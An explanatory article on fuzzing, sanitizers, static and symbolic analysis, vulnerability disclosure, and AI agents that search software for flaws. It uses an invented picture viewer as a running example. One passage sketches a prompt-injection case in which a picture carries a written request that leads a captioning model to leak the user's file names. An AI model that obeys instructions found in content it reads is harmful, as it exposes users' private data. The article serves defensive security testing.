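# Stress-Testing and Automated Vulnerability Search: Finding Defects Before They Are Exploited

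## What is tested, and how a flaw becomes an attack

Stress-testing means giving a system hostile or extreme inputs, or running it under abnormal conditions, to make it fail while its owner can still repair it. In automated vulnerability search, software does much of this work. One tool generates inputs or scans the code, and another checks whether something went wrong. Engineers apply both methods to ordinary software and, more recently, to AI models. Attackers can run the same tools on the same programs, so it matters who finds a flaw and what they do next.

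### Defects, vulnerabilities and exploits

In an invented picture viewer, each picture file begins with a title, which the viewer copies into a stretch of memory with room for 50 characters. The programmer forgot to check the title's length. That omission is a defect, a mistake in the program, whether or not anyone ever runs into it. Most users never will, because their titles are short. But a 400-character title runs past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which usually crashes the viewer.

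A vulnerability is a defect that someone can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. Whether the defect here is a vulnerability depends on who can supply the file. A long title would be a nuisance if people opened only pictures they had made themselves. But people also open pictures that arrive by email, so a stranger can choose the title, and the overwritten memory may include data that determine which instructions the computer runs next. An exploit is the input or procedure that achieves the attacker's aim. In this case, it is a picture file whose overlong title contains bytes arranged so that the picture viewer runs the stranger's commands.

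Institutions differ on which defects count as vulnerabilities, so two counts of vulnerabilities may measure different things. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, require a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses broader definitions from the US standards institute NIST. These include weaknesses in security procedures, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who asks would count. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, are stricter. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* reserves their private security list for urgent, easily exploited bugs that give an attacker a capability he should not have on a correctly configured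 system. The developers say that most of the bugs people report there are ordinary ones.

### Stress tests and the first fuzzing study

An ordinary test of the viewer opens a normal picture and checks that it appears on the screen. A stress test deliberately gives the viewer abnormal input, such as a title of 100,000 characters or a file that breaks off halfway. Every such test needs an oracle, the rule or tool that decides whether a run has failed. The simplest rule for the viewer is that it must neither crash nor hang (run forever without responding). This rule is easy to check, but it misses many defects. For example, the long title might overwrite memory that the viewer never uses again, and the picture would still appear normally.

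Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace it to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Noise on the line put stray characters into his commands, which he expected, but he was surprised that they crashed standard programs. According to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, Barton Miller set the problem as a class project in the autumn of 1988, and *Communications of the ACM* published the results in December 1990.

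The team wrote a small program, fuzz, that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and fed these to 88 utilities, the everyday programs that come with the Unix operating system. On the six versions of Unix where they tested more than one utility, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. IBM's AIX had gone through commercial product testing but did hardly better than the rest, with 12 of its 49 utilities failing. One of the most common causes was a failure to check the length of input, the same mistake as in the picture viewer. The utility tsort read text of any length into spaces that held only 50 characters. Two other programs, ftp and telnet, crashed because they used a standard input routine that cannot check length. The Internet worm of 1988 had entered computers through the same routine.

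The percentages count programs that failed, and a crash is not necessarily a vulnerability. Miller and colleagues suggested only that some of the bugs might indicate future security holes, and said they could not estimate how many bugs remained. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) repeated the tests in *Fuzz Revisited* and found the systems noticeably more reliable but still failing at significant rates. They also simulated a computer with no spare memory and could crash almost half of the programs they tested that way. Miller, Cooksey and Moore (2006) repeated the random-input tests on Apple's Mac OS X in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*. They crashed only 7% of the command-line utilities, but 22 of 30 graphical programs crashed or hung. Many modern fuzzers add feedback to the random method by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of a program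 and building further inputs from them (coverage-guided fuzzing).

### From mistake to installed fix

The programmer introduces the viewer's flaw by leaving out the length check, and it may remain in released copies for years. Then a researcher fuzzes the viewer and sees a crash. To show that the flaw is real, she needs a proof of vulnerability, in this case a picture file that makes the viewer fail on anyone's computer. The kernel developers insist on such a reproducer and add that an issue nobody can reproduce is by definition not exploitable. This is a sensible rule for sorting reports, but it is too strong as a claim about software, because some failures depend on timing. Miller and colleagues described a crash in the editor emacs that happened only if a particular keystroke arrived during the brief moment when the program was suspending itself.

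The researcher next reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning whoever maintains the viewer. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others and writes a fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys AI-driven vulnerability research and compares it with public records, counts a fix as correct only if it removes the cause without breaking the software. A fix can block the researcher's file without meeting that standard. For example, if the vendor makes the viewer reject titles longer than 100 characters, her file with its 400-character title becomes harmless, but an 80-character title still overruns the 50-character space. In an earlier study cited in *SoK*, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

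Finally the vendor releases the corrected version and users install it. Until they do, their copies have the same flaw as before.

### Where an attacker can arrive first

An attacker who finds the missing length check before anyone else has a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds or uses it. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. That average includes only attacks that someone eventually noticed.

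A second opening comes between report and fix, when the report may leak or someone else may find the flaw independently (rediscovery). Releasing the fix creates a third, because anyone can compare the old viewer with the new one, notice the added length check and work out what a long title does to the old version. In demonstrations that Lbath and colleagues collected, AI systems built exploits from public fixes within hours, whereas a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of an enterprise's machines. Security specialists call the delay between a public fix and its installation the patch gap.

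Attackers also sometimes exploit a vulnerability before its public record appears. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues vulnerabilities for which it has reliable evidence of an attack. In each year from 2022 to 2026, 24 to 30% of the vulnerabilities added within 90 days of their public record were added on or before the day the record appeared. The attacks must have begun even earlier, since CISA waits for evidence before adding a vulnerability.

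### Records, ratings and coordinated disclosure

That public record is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, and it gives one disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier. Authorised organisations, often the vendors themselves, assign the identifiers. Each record must name at least one affected product and, where known, the type or cause of the flaw. Under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a record does not show that the flaw has been fixed. The organisation may not assign an identifier to a vulnerability that will stay secret. A flaw that the viewer's vendor finds and fixes without an announcement therefore does not appear in the catalogue, although the rules recommend disclosure whenever users have to act. If thirty other programs contain the same title-reading code, one record covers them all.

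Many records also carry a severity rating. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10, where 7 or more is High and 9 or more is Critical. The base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether the victim must do something first and how much the attacker gains. The viewer's flaw scores lower because somebody has to open the picture. A high score means that an attack would be easy or damaging, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will attack.

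In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, and the details become public after a fix or a set period, commonly 90 days. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* argues that a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one is available. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* points out that many open-source projects instead handle security flaws in public so that more people review both the problem and the solution. The finder and vendor negotiate the timetable in coordinated disclosure, whereas the finder sets it in what people used to call "responsible" disclosure. CERT/CC advises against the older term because vendors use it to accuse finders who publish without a patch of being irresponsible, and finders say the same of vendors who are slow to release one.

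Disclosure periods differ in length and in when they start. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. The kernel developers hold back a finished fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, counted from the start of the release process.

All these embargoes depend on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. By one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, other parties rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If those rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, the risk during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%, which seems worth taking for an orderly repair.

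AI tools have put that low figure in doubt. In April 2026, Clemens Lang wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that independent groups, all using language models, had reported the same issue within the embargo period. The Linux kernel documentation now requires reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because in the security team's experience several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters must still keep the reproducer private until a maintainer asks for it. In the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread about such a rule, one participant objected that anyone can in theory find any bug in open-source code, and that this is a poor reason to disclose one immediately. The objection has some force, because duplicate reports show that well-meaning researchers find the same bugs, but neither Lang nor the kernel developers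 give a count of how often an attacker had found the bug too.

### How an AI model differs

Suppose the vendor adds an AI model to the viewer to write captions, and forbids it to reveal the names of the user's other files. A stranger sends a picture that contains a written request for those names, and the model sometimes puts them into a caption that the user then publishes. The stranger has made the system do what its owner forbids, even though the surrounding code may have run as the programmers intended. The failure comes from the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and usually nobody can identify a handful that are wrong. The vendor can't fix this by adding a length check. It can retrain the model or add a filter, but either remedy may make the failure rarer without eliminating it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download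 and run its parameters, neither remedy changes the copies already downloaded.

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same picture may succeed as an attack once and fail the next time. This makes the kernel developers' demand for a reproducer harder to meet. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries with the owner's permission and therefore record the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. The oracle, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, is also harder to define. A crash is obvious, but someone has to judge whether a caption gave away too much.

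The CVE system fits such failures only in part. The CVE Program's rules forbid granting or refusing an identifier solely because the technology is AI. But under another rule, which does not mention AI, bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A filter on a model's captions is arguably this kind of detection. The rules also treat vulnerabilities as separate if a vendor could fix each one independently. If one round of retraining stops a hundred wordings of the same request, it is hard to say how many vulnerabilities those wordings represent.

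### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers every step from a programmer's mistake to an attack. In real software, a researcher can check every flaw that a tool reports but cannot list those it missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate AI systems by precision, the share of reported flaws that prove real, and treat recall separately, as the share of existing flaws that a search finds. Few public records identify the tool used to find a flaw or carry out an intrusion, so a change in the totals does not by itself show its cause.

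| Evidence | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical theory | Residual risk, the chance of failure that remains after testing has stopped finding failures | Attackers, who choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random |
| Controlled tests on programs with known flaws | Both precision and recall | Performance on code that nobody prepared for a test |
| Searches of real software | Precision, and the number of new flaws | Recall |
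| Records of repair | The share of reports that led to a fix, and the time it took | Whether users installed the fix |
| Records of attacks | The time between disclosure and the first known attack | Attacks that nobody noticed |

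## How automated tools search software

An automated search needs a way to choose what to try next and a way to tell whether the system failed, called an oracle. Some tools choose without information about the program, while others use its code or a record of its last run, so they find different flaws.

### Load testing and fault injection

The simplest tools run the code unchanged under different conditions. In load testing, engineers send a system more and more work until it slows down or fails. They need a program that imitates users and a maximum acceptable response time. Suppose the vendor of the picture viewer also runs a website that converts pictures. A load test might send it 100 pictures a second, then 200, then 400, and show that the site runs out of memory at 400. This weakness matters because an attacker could also send 400 pictures a second. But the test would never find the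 missing length check, because all its pictures have titles of ordinary length.

Fault injection means making a component fail on purpose. A tool cuts a network connection, fills a disk or refuses a request for memory, and engineers watch how the rest of the system responds. Miller and colleagues did this in 1995 when they simulated a computer with no spare memory. The method tests error-handling code, which seldom runs on ordinary inputs.

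Chaos engineering is the practice of injecting faults into a live service. Engineers first define normal operation, for example that 99.9% of pictures convert successfully, then shut down a server or delay its replies and check whether the service still meets that standard. A live experiment can uncover failures that depend on the real arrangement of machines, which a test copy never reproduces exactly. It can also disrupt the service for customers, so engineers start with a small share of the traffic and keep a quick way to stop the experiment. Load tests and injected faults mostly expose outages and lost data, and seldom expose a flaw that only a carefully crafted file triggers.

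### The coverage-guided loop

Fuzzing varies the input itself. The streams of random characters that crashed Unix utilities in 1988 would do little to the viewer, because it would reject almost all of them at once as not being pictures. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets further by starting from real pictures and building on whatever makes the program do something new. Michał Zalewski's American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which he released in 2013, made the method popular, and volunteers maintain a successor called AFL++. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* gives the loop in six steps. Applied to the viewer, they are:

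1. Someone supplies seed inputs, such as a handful of small, valid pictures, and the fuzzer puts them into a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes the next picture from the queue.
3. It trims the picture as far as it can without changing what the viewer does with it.
4. It mutates the picture again and again, and runs the viewer on each altered copy.
5. If a copy makes the viewer do something that no earlier picture made it do, the fuzzer adds that copy to the queue.
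6. It goes back to step 2.

Whenever a copy crashes or hangs the viewer, the fuzzer saves it for a person to examine.

The fuzzer makes most mutations without using any knowledge of what the data means. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which its maintainers mark as rather outdated, AFL begins by flipping bits one after another, adding and subtracting small numbers, and inserting numbers that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest possible integer. Later it combines random changes and splices files together. The fuzzer uses information about the program only when selecting which copies to keep.

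That information comes from instrumentation, a few extra instructions that the compiler inserts at every branch when it turns source code into a runnable program. These instructions record each edge, meaning a move from one block of code to the next. Recording edges makes it possible to distinguish runs that visit the same blocks in a different order. If one picture takes the viewer through blocks A, B, C, D, E and another takes it through A, B, D, C, E, the second uses the new edges BD, DC and CE. AFL also counts how often each edge occurs and sorts the counts into eight ranges, among them 16 to 31 and 32 to 127. A copy joins the queue if it uses a new edge or moves an edge's count into a range that no earlier input had reached.

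The ranges help the fuzzer find the viewer's flaw. Suppose the viewer copies the title one character at a time and the seed picture's title has 20 characters. A mutation that doubles the title moves the copying loop's count from the 16–31 range to the 32–127 range. The fuzzer keeps this picture although nothing has gone wrong yet, so later mutations start much nearer the 50-character limit.

AFL's documentation includes a small experiment on the value of this feedback. The target was patch, a utility that applies lists of changes to files, and the seed was a meaningless text file that exercised 163 edges. Blind fuzzing with a comparable number of runs reached 265 edges. A fuzzer that kept inputs for reaching new blocks got to 1,130, one that kept them for new edges got to 2,070, and AFL's combination of edges and counts got to 2,597. In a second experiment, with a valid seed file and only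 simple, orderly mutations, the gap was much smaller. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and AFL reached 2,040, so a good seed can replace part of what feedback provides. Both experiments used the same program and mainly measured coverage. AFL found one crash in the second experiment and blind fuzzing found none, which is too little evidence to compare how well they find flaws.

By default, AFL abandons any run that takes more than about five times as long as normal, because it could test many fast inputs in the time one slow input takes. It can therefore miss a flaw that appears only after a long computation.

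### What a fuzzer cannot reach

A fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes the generated bytes to the code under test. The harness determines which code the fuzzer can reach. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a mature library that converts text between encodings. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, already had a harness for the library, but it called the standard conversion function, which always reserves enough space for its output. Further fuzzing through that harness would not have found the flaw, which was in a variant that writes into space supplied by the caller and checks for room only after writing.

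Fuzzers miss other flaws because they get no feedback as they come closer to triggering them. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, found one in the Linux kernel's networking code that had survived from January 2022 to March 2026, although Google's kernel fuzzer syzkaller had been running throughout. The failure occurred only if one thread (a strand of work that runs alongside others) was sending data over a group of network links just as another thread added a link to the group. A fuzzer could cover the sending code and the configuration code separately, after which a near miss in the timing produced no new coverage, so the fuzzer had no signal for keeping the inputs that came closest.

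### Sanitizers

Sanitizers catch overruns that cause no crash, such as a title that spills only into unused memory. The compiler adds these checks to a test version of the program, and they stop it as soon as it breaks a rule. AddressSanitizer detects access outside a reserved stretch of memory and use of memory the program has already given back. It would stop the viewer at the 51st character. MemorySanitizer detects reads of memory the program has not yet filled, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations such as an integer growing past its maximum.

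These checks slow the program and use more memory, so testers normally leave them out of the version that users install. They also catch an error only when it occurs during a run, and each sanitizer detects only its own class of error. Sheng and colleagues therefore assign a separate worker to every pairing of a fuzzer with a sanitizer. No sanitizer can check whether a program permits something it should not. If the vendor's website let one customer open another's private pictures, every memory access would still be valid. Bajaj and colleagues make the same point about missing permission checks, where the flaw is an absence of code and sanitizers report nothing.

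The choice of oracle affects what a tool's makers count as a vulnerability. Sheng and colleagues define one as a place in the code where some input triggers a sanitizer's alarm on every run. This definition lets anyone repeat the result, but it leaves out permission errors and failures that depend on timing, and it includes crashes that no attacker could exploit.

### Differential testing

Some errors produce a wrong answer without causing a crash. To detect them, a tester needs to know the right answer, which is often unavailable for millions of generated inputs. Differential testing avoids this problem by giving the same input to two programs that should produce the same result and treating any difference as a possible failure. The second program can be a competitor's program, an older release, or the same source code compiled with different settings. If two image viewers display the same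 picture at widths of 200 and 300 points, at least one of them is wrong.

Differential testing suits file formats, compilers and cryptography, where several programs implement one specification. A disagreement between programs can itself be a security problem. For example, an email filter may read a harmless title in a file while a viewer reads a malicious one from the same bytes, so the malicious title gets through. The tester needs a second implementation and a rule for ignoring differences that the specification allows. Writing this rule can take longer than running the comparison.

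A test that compares the outputs of two programs can pass when both contain the same mistake. This is a realistic worry because people and AI models that rewrite software tend to repeat its old errors. Bajaj and colleagues had AI agents rewrite 24 widely used libraries from the programming language C into Rust. They told the agents about earlier flaws in the originals and instructed them to avoid these. A single automated search of the rewritten libraries still found an average of several old flaws per library.

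### A check on four bytes

Files in many formats begin with fixed "magic bytes", and a program that doesn't find them stops reading. Similarly, an image viewer might run its code for one kind of picture only if a certain 4-byte value in the file equals a constant. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) presents a check of this kind as a standard obstacle for fuzzers, with a bug in the code that runs as soon as the check passes.

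Four bytes can hold 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion. At 1,000 tries a second, trying them all takes 49.7 days, and on average the right one is found halfway through. A fuzzer that guesses at random and can repeat earlier guesses needs 2^32 tries on average, and after 50 days there is still a 37% chance that it hasn't found the right value. Both calculations assume that the fuzzer is already set to change the correct four bytes of the file.

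If the program compares the four-byte value one byte at a time and the coverage record shows each match, the fuzzer can search for each byte separately. Once the first byte is right, the program moves on to compare the second, which is a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps the file. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the search needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about one second.

The full saving requires the fuzzer to change the right byte each time, try each value only once, and leave alone the bytes it has already matched. If it instead picks one byte at random in a 1,000-byte file and gives it a random value, each match takes 256,000 tries on average. All four matches then take about a million tries, or 17 minutes, which is a thousand times slower than the ideal case but still far faster than 50 days. The program must also compare the bytes exactly as they appear in the file.

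Ordinary programs often violate the first assumption, because a processor can compare four bytes in a single instruction. *FairFuzz* (2017) explains that AFL then records no new coverage when three of the four bytes are right. FairFuzz, a modified version of AFL, did well on an XML parser's keywords only because the parser compared them byte by byte. A programmer nicknamed laf-intel addressed the problem by making the compiler split large comparisons into smaller ones. According to AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, users have to turn this on themselves.

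A dictionary of likely constants can also help, but *WEIZZ* (2019) points out that the fuzzer still has to discover where each one belongs. Some newer fuzzers monitor the comparison. They record the value the program required and the value it received, search the input file for the received value, and replace it with the required one. This works well as long as the program has hardly altered the bytes before comparing them.

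Checksums are an obstacle for tools that test a program by mutating its input files. A checksum is a number computed from the rest of the file, and the program rejects the file if the stored number doesn't match. Mutating the protected bytes makes the stored number wrong, and a random change has almost no chance of also correcting it. Testers commonly remove the check from their test version or write a mutator that recomputes the number. If they remove the check, they have to correct the checksum in any crashing file before they can confirm that it also crashes the real program.

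### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. The tool first builds a model of the program, such as a graph showing the order in which statements can run and where each value goes. Taint analysis, a common form, marks all data that an outsider controls and follows it through this graph. In the viewer, it would mark the title as it is read from the file, follow it to the 50-character space and issue a warning because the program never checks the title's length along the way. Simpler tools look for patterns that have caused trouble before, such as any call to the input routine that crashed ftp and telnet. Static analysis requires no seeds or harness, and it can inspect code that tests would rarely reach.

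Static analysis raises false alarms because it over-approximates what a program can do, so it also considers behaviour that never occurs. If the viewer's file-opening code already refused titles of more than 50 characters, a tool that failed to connect the two functions would still issue its warning. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) cite studies of open-source projects with false-positive rates from a few per cent to over 40%, depending on the tool's settings and the method of evaluation. They also cite a survey in which only about 20% of developers said they actively used such tools. Their own product competes with static analysers, but false alarms are an old complaint. Developers who have to read many irrelevant warnings start to ignore all of them.

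Static tools also miss flaws that no rule covers, and faulty code that looks right at a glance. One function in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, was supposed to reuse a block of memory if it was large enough. The programmer reversed the comparison, so the function reused memory that was too small. The flaw shipped in September 2023 and Apple fixed it in March 2026. A rule that tests only whether the code checks the size would not have flagged it. Bajaj and colleagues found the error with a language model, which can also consider what the programmer meant to do. Here, a comment just above the check stated the intention correctly. They add that a fuzzer would have needed a harness that varied both the size of the memory and the incoming network data.

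### Symbolic execution and path explosion

Symbolic execution works through a program with the input treated as an unknown, like x in algebra. At each branch, the tool records the condition for taking one path or the other. When it reaches a point of interest, it passes the collected conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. For the 4-byte check, the only condition is that x equals the constant, so the solver returns the answer at once. For the viewer's flaw, the conditions would be that the file is a valid picture and that its title has more than 50 characters. The result would be a concrete file that the tester can open in the viewer to demonstrate the flaw.

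The main reason symbolic execution doesn't scale to large programs is that the number of paths grows too quickly, a problem researchers call path explosion. A program with 10 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2^10 = 1,024 possible paths, and one with 40 has about 1.1 trillion. Loops can add far more. If the viewer accepts titles of up to 400 characters and treats letters and symbols differently, the full-length titles alone give 2^400 paths. Conditions that involve encryption are also hard for solvers, because good encryption is designed to be hard to reverse.

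AFL avoids path explosion by checking only whether an input used a new edge or ran an edge a number of times that falls in a new range, rather than comparing whole paths. It discards inputs that only combine familiar edges in a new order. This keeps the queue for a typical program between 1,000 and 10,000 files, but AFL does not specifically search for flaws that depend on one particular combination of steps.

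Concolic execution is a compromise in which the tool runs the program on a real input and records the conditions along that one path. It then reverses a single condition and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other branch. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) describes a system called Driller that switched to this method when its fuzzer got stuck, and later systems that ran the fuzzer and concolic execution in parallel. The fuzzer quickly explores code that is easy to reach, while the solver handles conditions such as the 4-byte check. Tool builders can also limit the depth of the search. When Bajaj and colleagues used symbolic execution on Windows drivers, they followed function calls at most three layers deep.

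### An AI agent's loop

Someone still has to write the harness, identify functions that might be weak, and work out why a test file failed. Until recently, human experts did most of this work, but AI agents can now do some of it. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a code search, a compiler or a fuzzer, and choose its next step based on the results.

An agent testing the viewer might first read the code that opens pictures and see that the title is copied into a space of 50 characters. It hypothesizes that a longer title will overrun this space. To test this, it writes a short program that builds a picture with a 400-character title, then opens the picture in a version of the viewer built with AddressSanitizer. The sanitizer reports no error, and a record of the run shows that the viewer rejected the picture for a wrong checksum before reading the title. The agent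 corrects the checksum and tries again, and this time the sanitizer stops the viewer while it is copying the title. The agent reports the flaw and attaches the picture as a proof of vulnerability. If every attempt had failed, it would have discarded the hypothesis and moved on.

The quality of the result depends heavily on the testing. Lbath and colleagues rate discovery and validation separately. In discovery, the system reports flaws without being pointed to a candidate, and in validation it confirms or rejects a candidate from any source. An agent can be good at discovery but poor at validation. Bajaj and colleagues had an agent examine the built-in software of a Bluetooth device, and it reported blank encryption keys as a vulnerability. The researchers insisted on a test. The captured radio traffic was unencrypted, and the device's settings never activated the code with the blank keys,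 so the agent revised its report. It had asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer for such tests and suggested which models to buy.

Closed-source software adds a step. The agents had only the compiled Windows drivers, so a decompiler first translated them into approximate source code. Most of the agents' hypotheses about flaws in this code were wrong, often because an agent had overlooked a check in another function. Symbolic execution could eliminate many of these hypotheses by showing that no input satisfied the conditions for the flaw. The agents also tried to construct inputs that would trigger the suspected flaws. This rarely worked, but when it did, it was strong evidence that the flaw was real.

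### FuzzingBrain V2

Sheng and colleagues built FuzzingBrain V2 around the fuzzers and sanitizers of OSS-Fuzz. Static analysis first lists the functions that a given harness can reach. One agent then divides this code into at most five features, such as the part of an image library that parses blocks of data. A second agent examines the functions one by one, because a model given many functions at once tends to concentrate on some and skip others. The agent records each possible flaw as a "suspicious point" and describes it by its place in the program's logic instead of by line number, because language models frequently invent line numbers.

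The second agent is instructed to report suspected flaws liberally. A third agent checks each suspicion and may reject it only if certain it is wrong, since a failed test does little harm and a missed flaw may never turn up again. In the developers' trial on 40 known flaws, the system recorded about 1,000 distinct suspicions, of which fewer than 100 passed this check.

A fourth agent tries to prove that the remaining suspected flaws are real. It writes code that produces several variants of a test file, and a fuzzer runs each variant under a sanitizer. If a variant doesn't trigger the flaw, the fuzzer keeps mutating it while the model prepares the next attempt. After 15 failures, the agent can also request a trace of which functions ran. In one case, the program overran a 60-entry table if a timestamp contained a leap second, the rare 61st second of a minute, but it rejected most such timestamps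 before they reached the table. The trace showed that the faulty function was never running, so the agent tried historical leap seconds until one got through.

A second fuzzer runs continuously in the background, starting from seeds that the agents supply. Some of these seeds come from suspicions that the third agent has rejected. Once in the trial, such a seed led the fuzzer to a real flaw that the third agent had dismissed.

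The system reports a flaw as confirmed only if there is a crash that others can repeat. The paper describing the system gives inconsistent counts of the flaws it found in real software. The abstract reports 29 new vulnerabilities, all confirmed and fixed, while the body reports 41, of which maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23.

### OpenAnt

OpenAnt, by Korda and Evron of the company Knostic, looks mainly for a different kind of flaw, in which a stranger's input reaches a sensitive operation such as a database query or a file access. It has six stages:

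1. A parser extracts every function and notes which functions call which.
2. A filter keeps the functions that outside input can reach and bundles each with the functions it calls.
3. A language model decides whether each bundle is exposed to attack.
4. A stronger model asks what the exposed code does, where its input comes from and what could go wrong.
5. The same model plays a remote attacker who has only a web browser and no administrator's password. It has to try several approaches, and an attack counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker.
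6. A model writes a test and a sealed environment (a container) to run it in. If the test itself breaks, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.

Across eight open-source projects, the filter reduced 64,132 functions to 2,281 before any language model was used. The third stage left 586, the fourth flagged 376, the simulated attacker left 190, and the tests reproduced 144. Korda and Evron put the cost of the whole run at $1,461 and estimate that it would have been about $23,700 without the filter. But if the filter wrongly discards a function, no later stage examines it. This is a real risk because programs often choose at run time which function to call, and a list made in advance can miss such calls. FuzzingBrain V2 explicitly instructs its agents to look for them. Korda and Evron chose not to measure recall because existing collections of flaws contain many kinds that OpenAnt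 doesn't look for, so nobody knows how many flaws the filter misses.

The paper calls the 190 findings "confirmed" and treats the 144 successful tests as independent validation. Both terms overstate the evidence, because the same family of language models identifies the suspected flaw, acts as the attacker and writes the test, and the test itself reports whether it succeeded. If the model is wrong about what an application permits, the test can contain the same error.

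Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a proof that the agents had run, but many of the reports were still false. In one, the agents claimed that a workflow exposed passwords, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's account could start it. In another, they objected that one user could see a second user's data, but the application's rules gave both users access to it. The proofs ran as intended, but the agents were wrong about what the owner forbids.

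### Why agents and fuzzers work together

Combining a language-model agent with a fuzzer has two advantages. With a sanitizer, the fuzzer can detect memory errors without relying on the agent's judgment, and it can make thousands of attempts in the time a language model takes to process one. But the fuzzer can't work out that a timestamp must contain a historical leap second. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds that agents currently take over the parts of fuzzing that require reasoning, such as writing harnesses and seeds, and leave the underlying machinery unchanged. The same division of labour appeared in the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants used language models to write seeds and mutators and to choose targets for the fuzzer, according to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's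 *AIxCC 2025* (2025) reports that the winning system combined fuzzers, symbolic execution and AI assistants so that one method could work where another failed.

The kernel flaw that depended on unlucky timing shows how an agent and a fuzzer can work together. The fuzzer on its own had missed the flaw for four years. An agent identified the functions for sending data and for changing the configuration as related, and directed the fuzzer to run them together more often. The fuzzer, which was faster than the agent, eventually ran them with the timing that triggered the flaw. Its crash report gave no clear cause and no reliable way to repeat the failure, so the agent formed a hypothesis about the timing and, after many failed attempts over several hours, wrote a program that reproduced the failure.

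Sheng and colleagues tried to measure each part's contribution by removing one at a time. The complete FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 flaws. Without the tools that trace a running program it found 28, which is good evidence that agents need to see what their test files do. Without the background fuzzer it found 35, a difference that could be chance, but each find took roughly twice as long. Without the fuzzer that works on individual suspicions it found only 19. That last figure is hard to interpret because this component also runs the agent's own test files, so removing it disables much more than random mutation. The trial therefore supports the combination mainly for speed and proof, and gives weaker evidence of how many additional flaws mutation finds.

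The combination also misses some flaws. FuzzingBrain V2 assumes that a single input triggers a flaw, so it cannot represent an attack in which one message corrupts the program's state and a second, normal message causes the crash. It also had trouble when the program crashed at one flaw before reaching another. Maintainers may then have to repair the first flaw before any tool that runs the program can find the second.

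## What a test without failures can show

Suppose a fuzzer has run on the picture viewer for a week without triggering a sanitizer report. The viewer may have no flaws left, or the fuzzer may have missed them. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any test short enough to finish would cover a negligible fraction of the cases and might miss whole classes of critical ones.

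Testers who can't be certain that a program is correct can still estimate its residual risk, the chance of failure that remains after a clean test. Even a tiny chance of error in each component matters in a large program. By Dijkstra's formula, a program with N components, each correct with probability p, is correct as a whole with probability roughly p^N. If each of 1,000 components has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole program has only about a 37% chance.

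### The rule of three

Suppose each run of the viewer fails with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened in the other runs. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

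Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require this rule for side effects that no patient in a drug trial had. If 1,500 patients took the drug, the side effect could still affect as many as 1 in 500.

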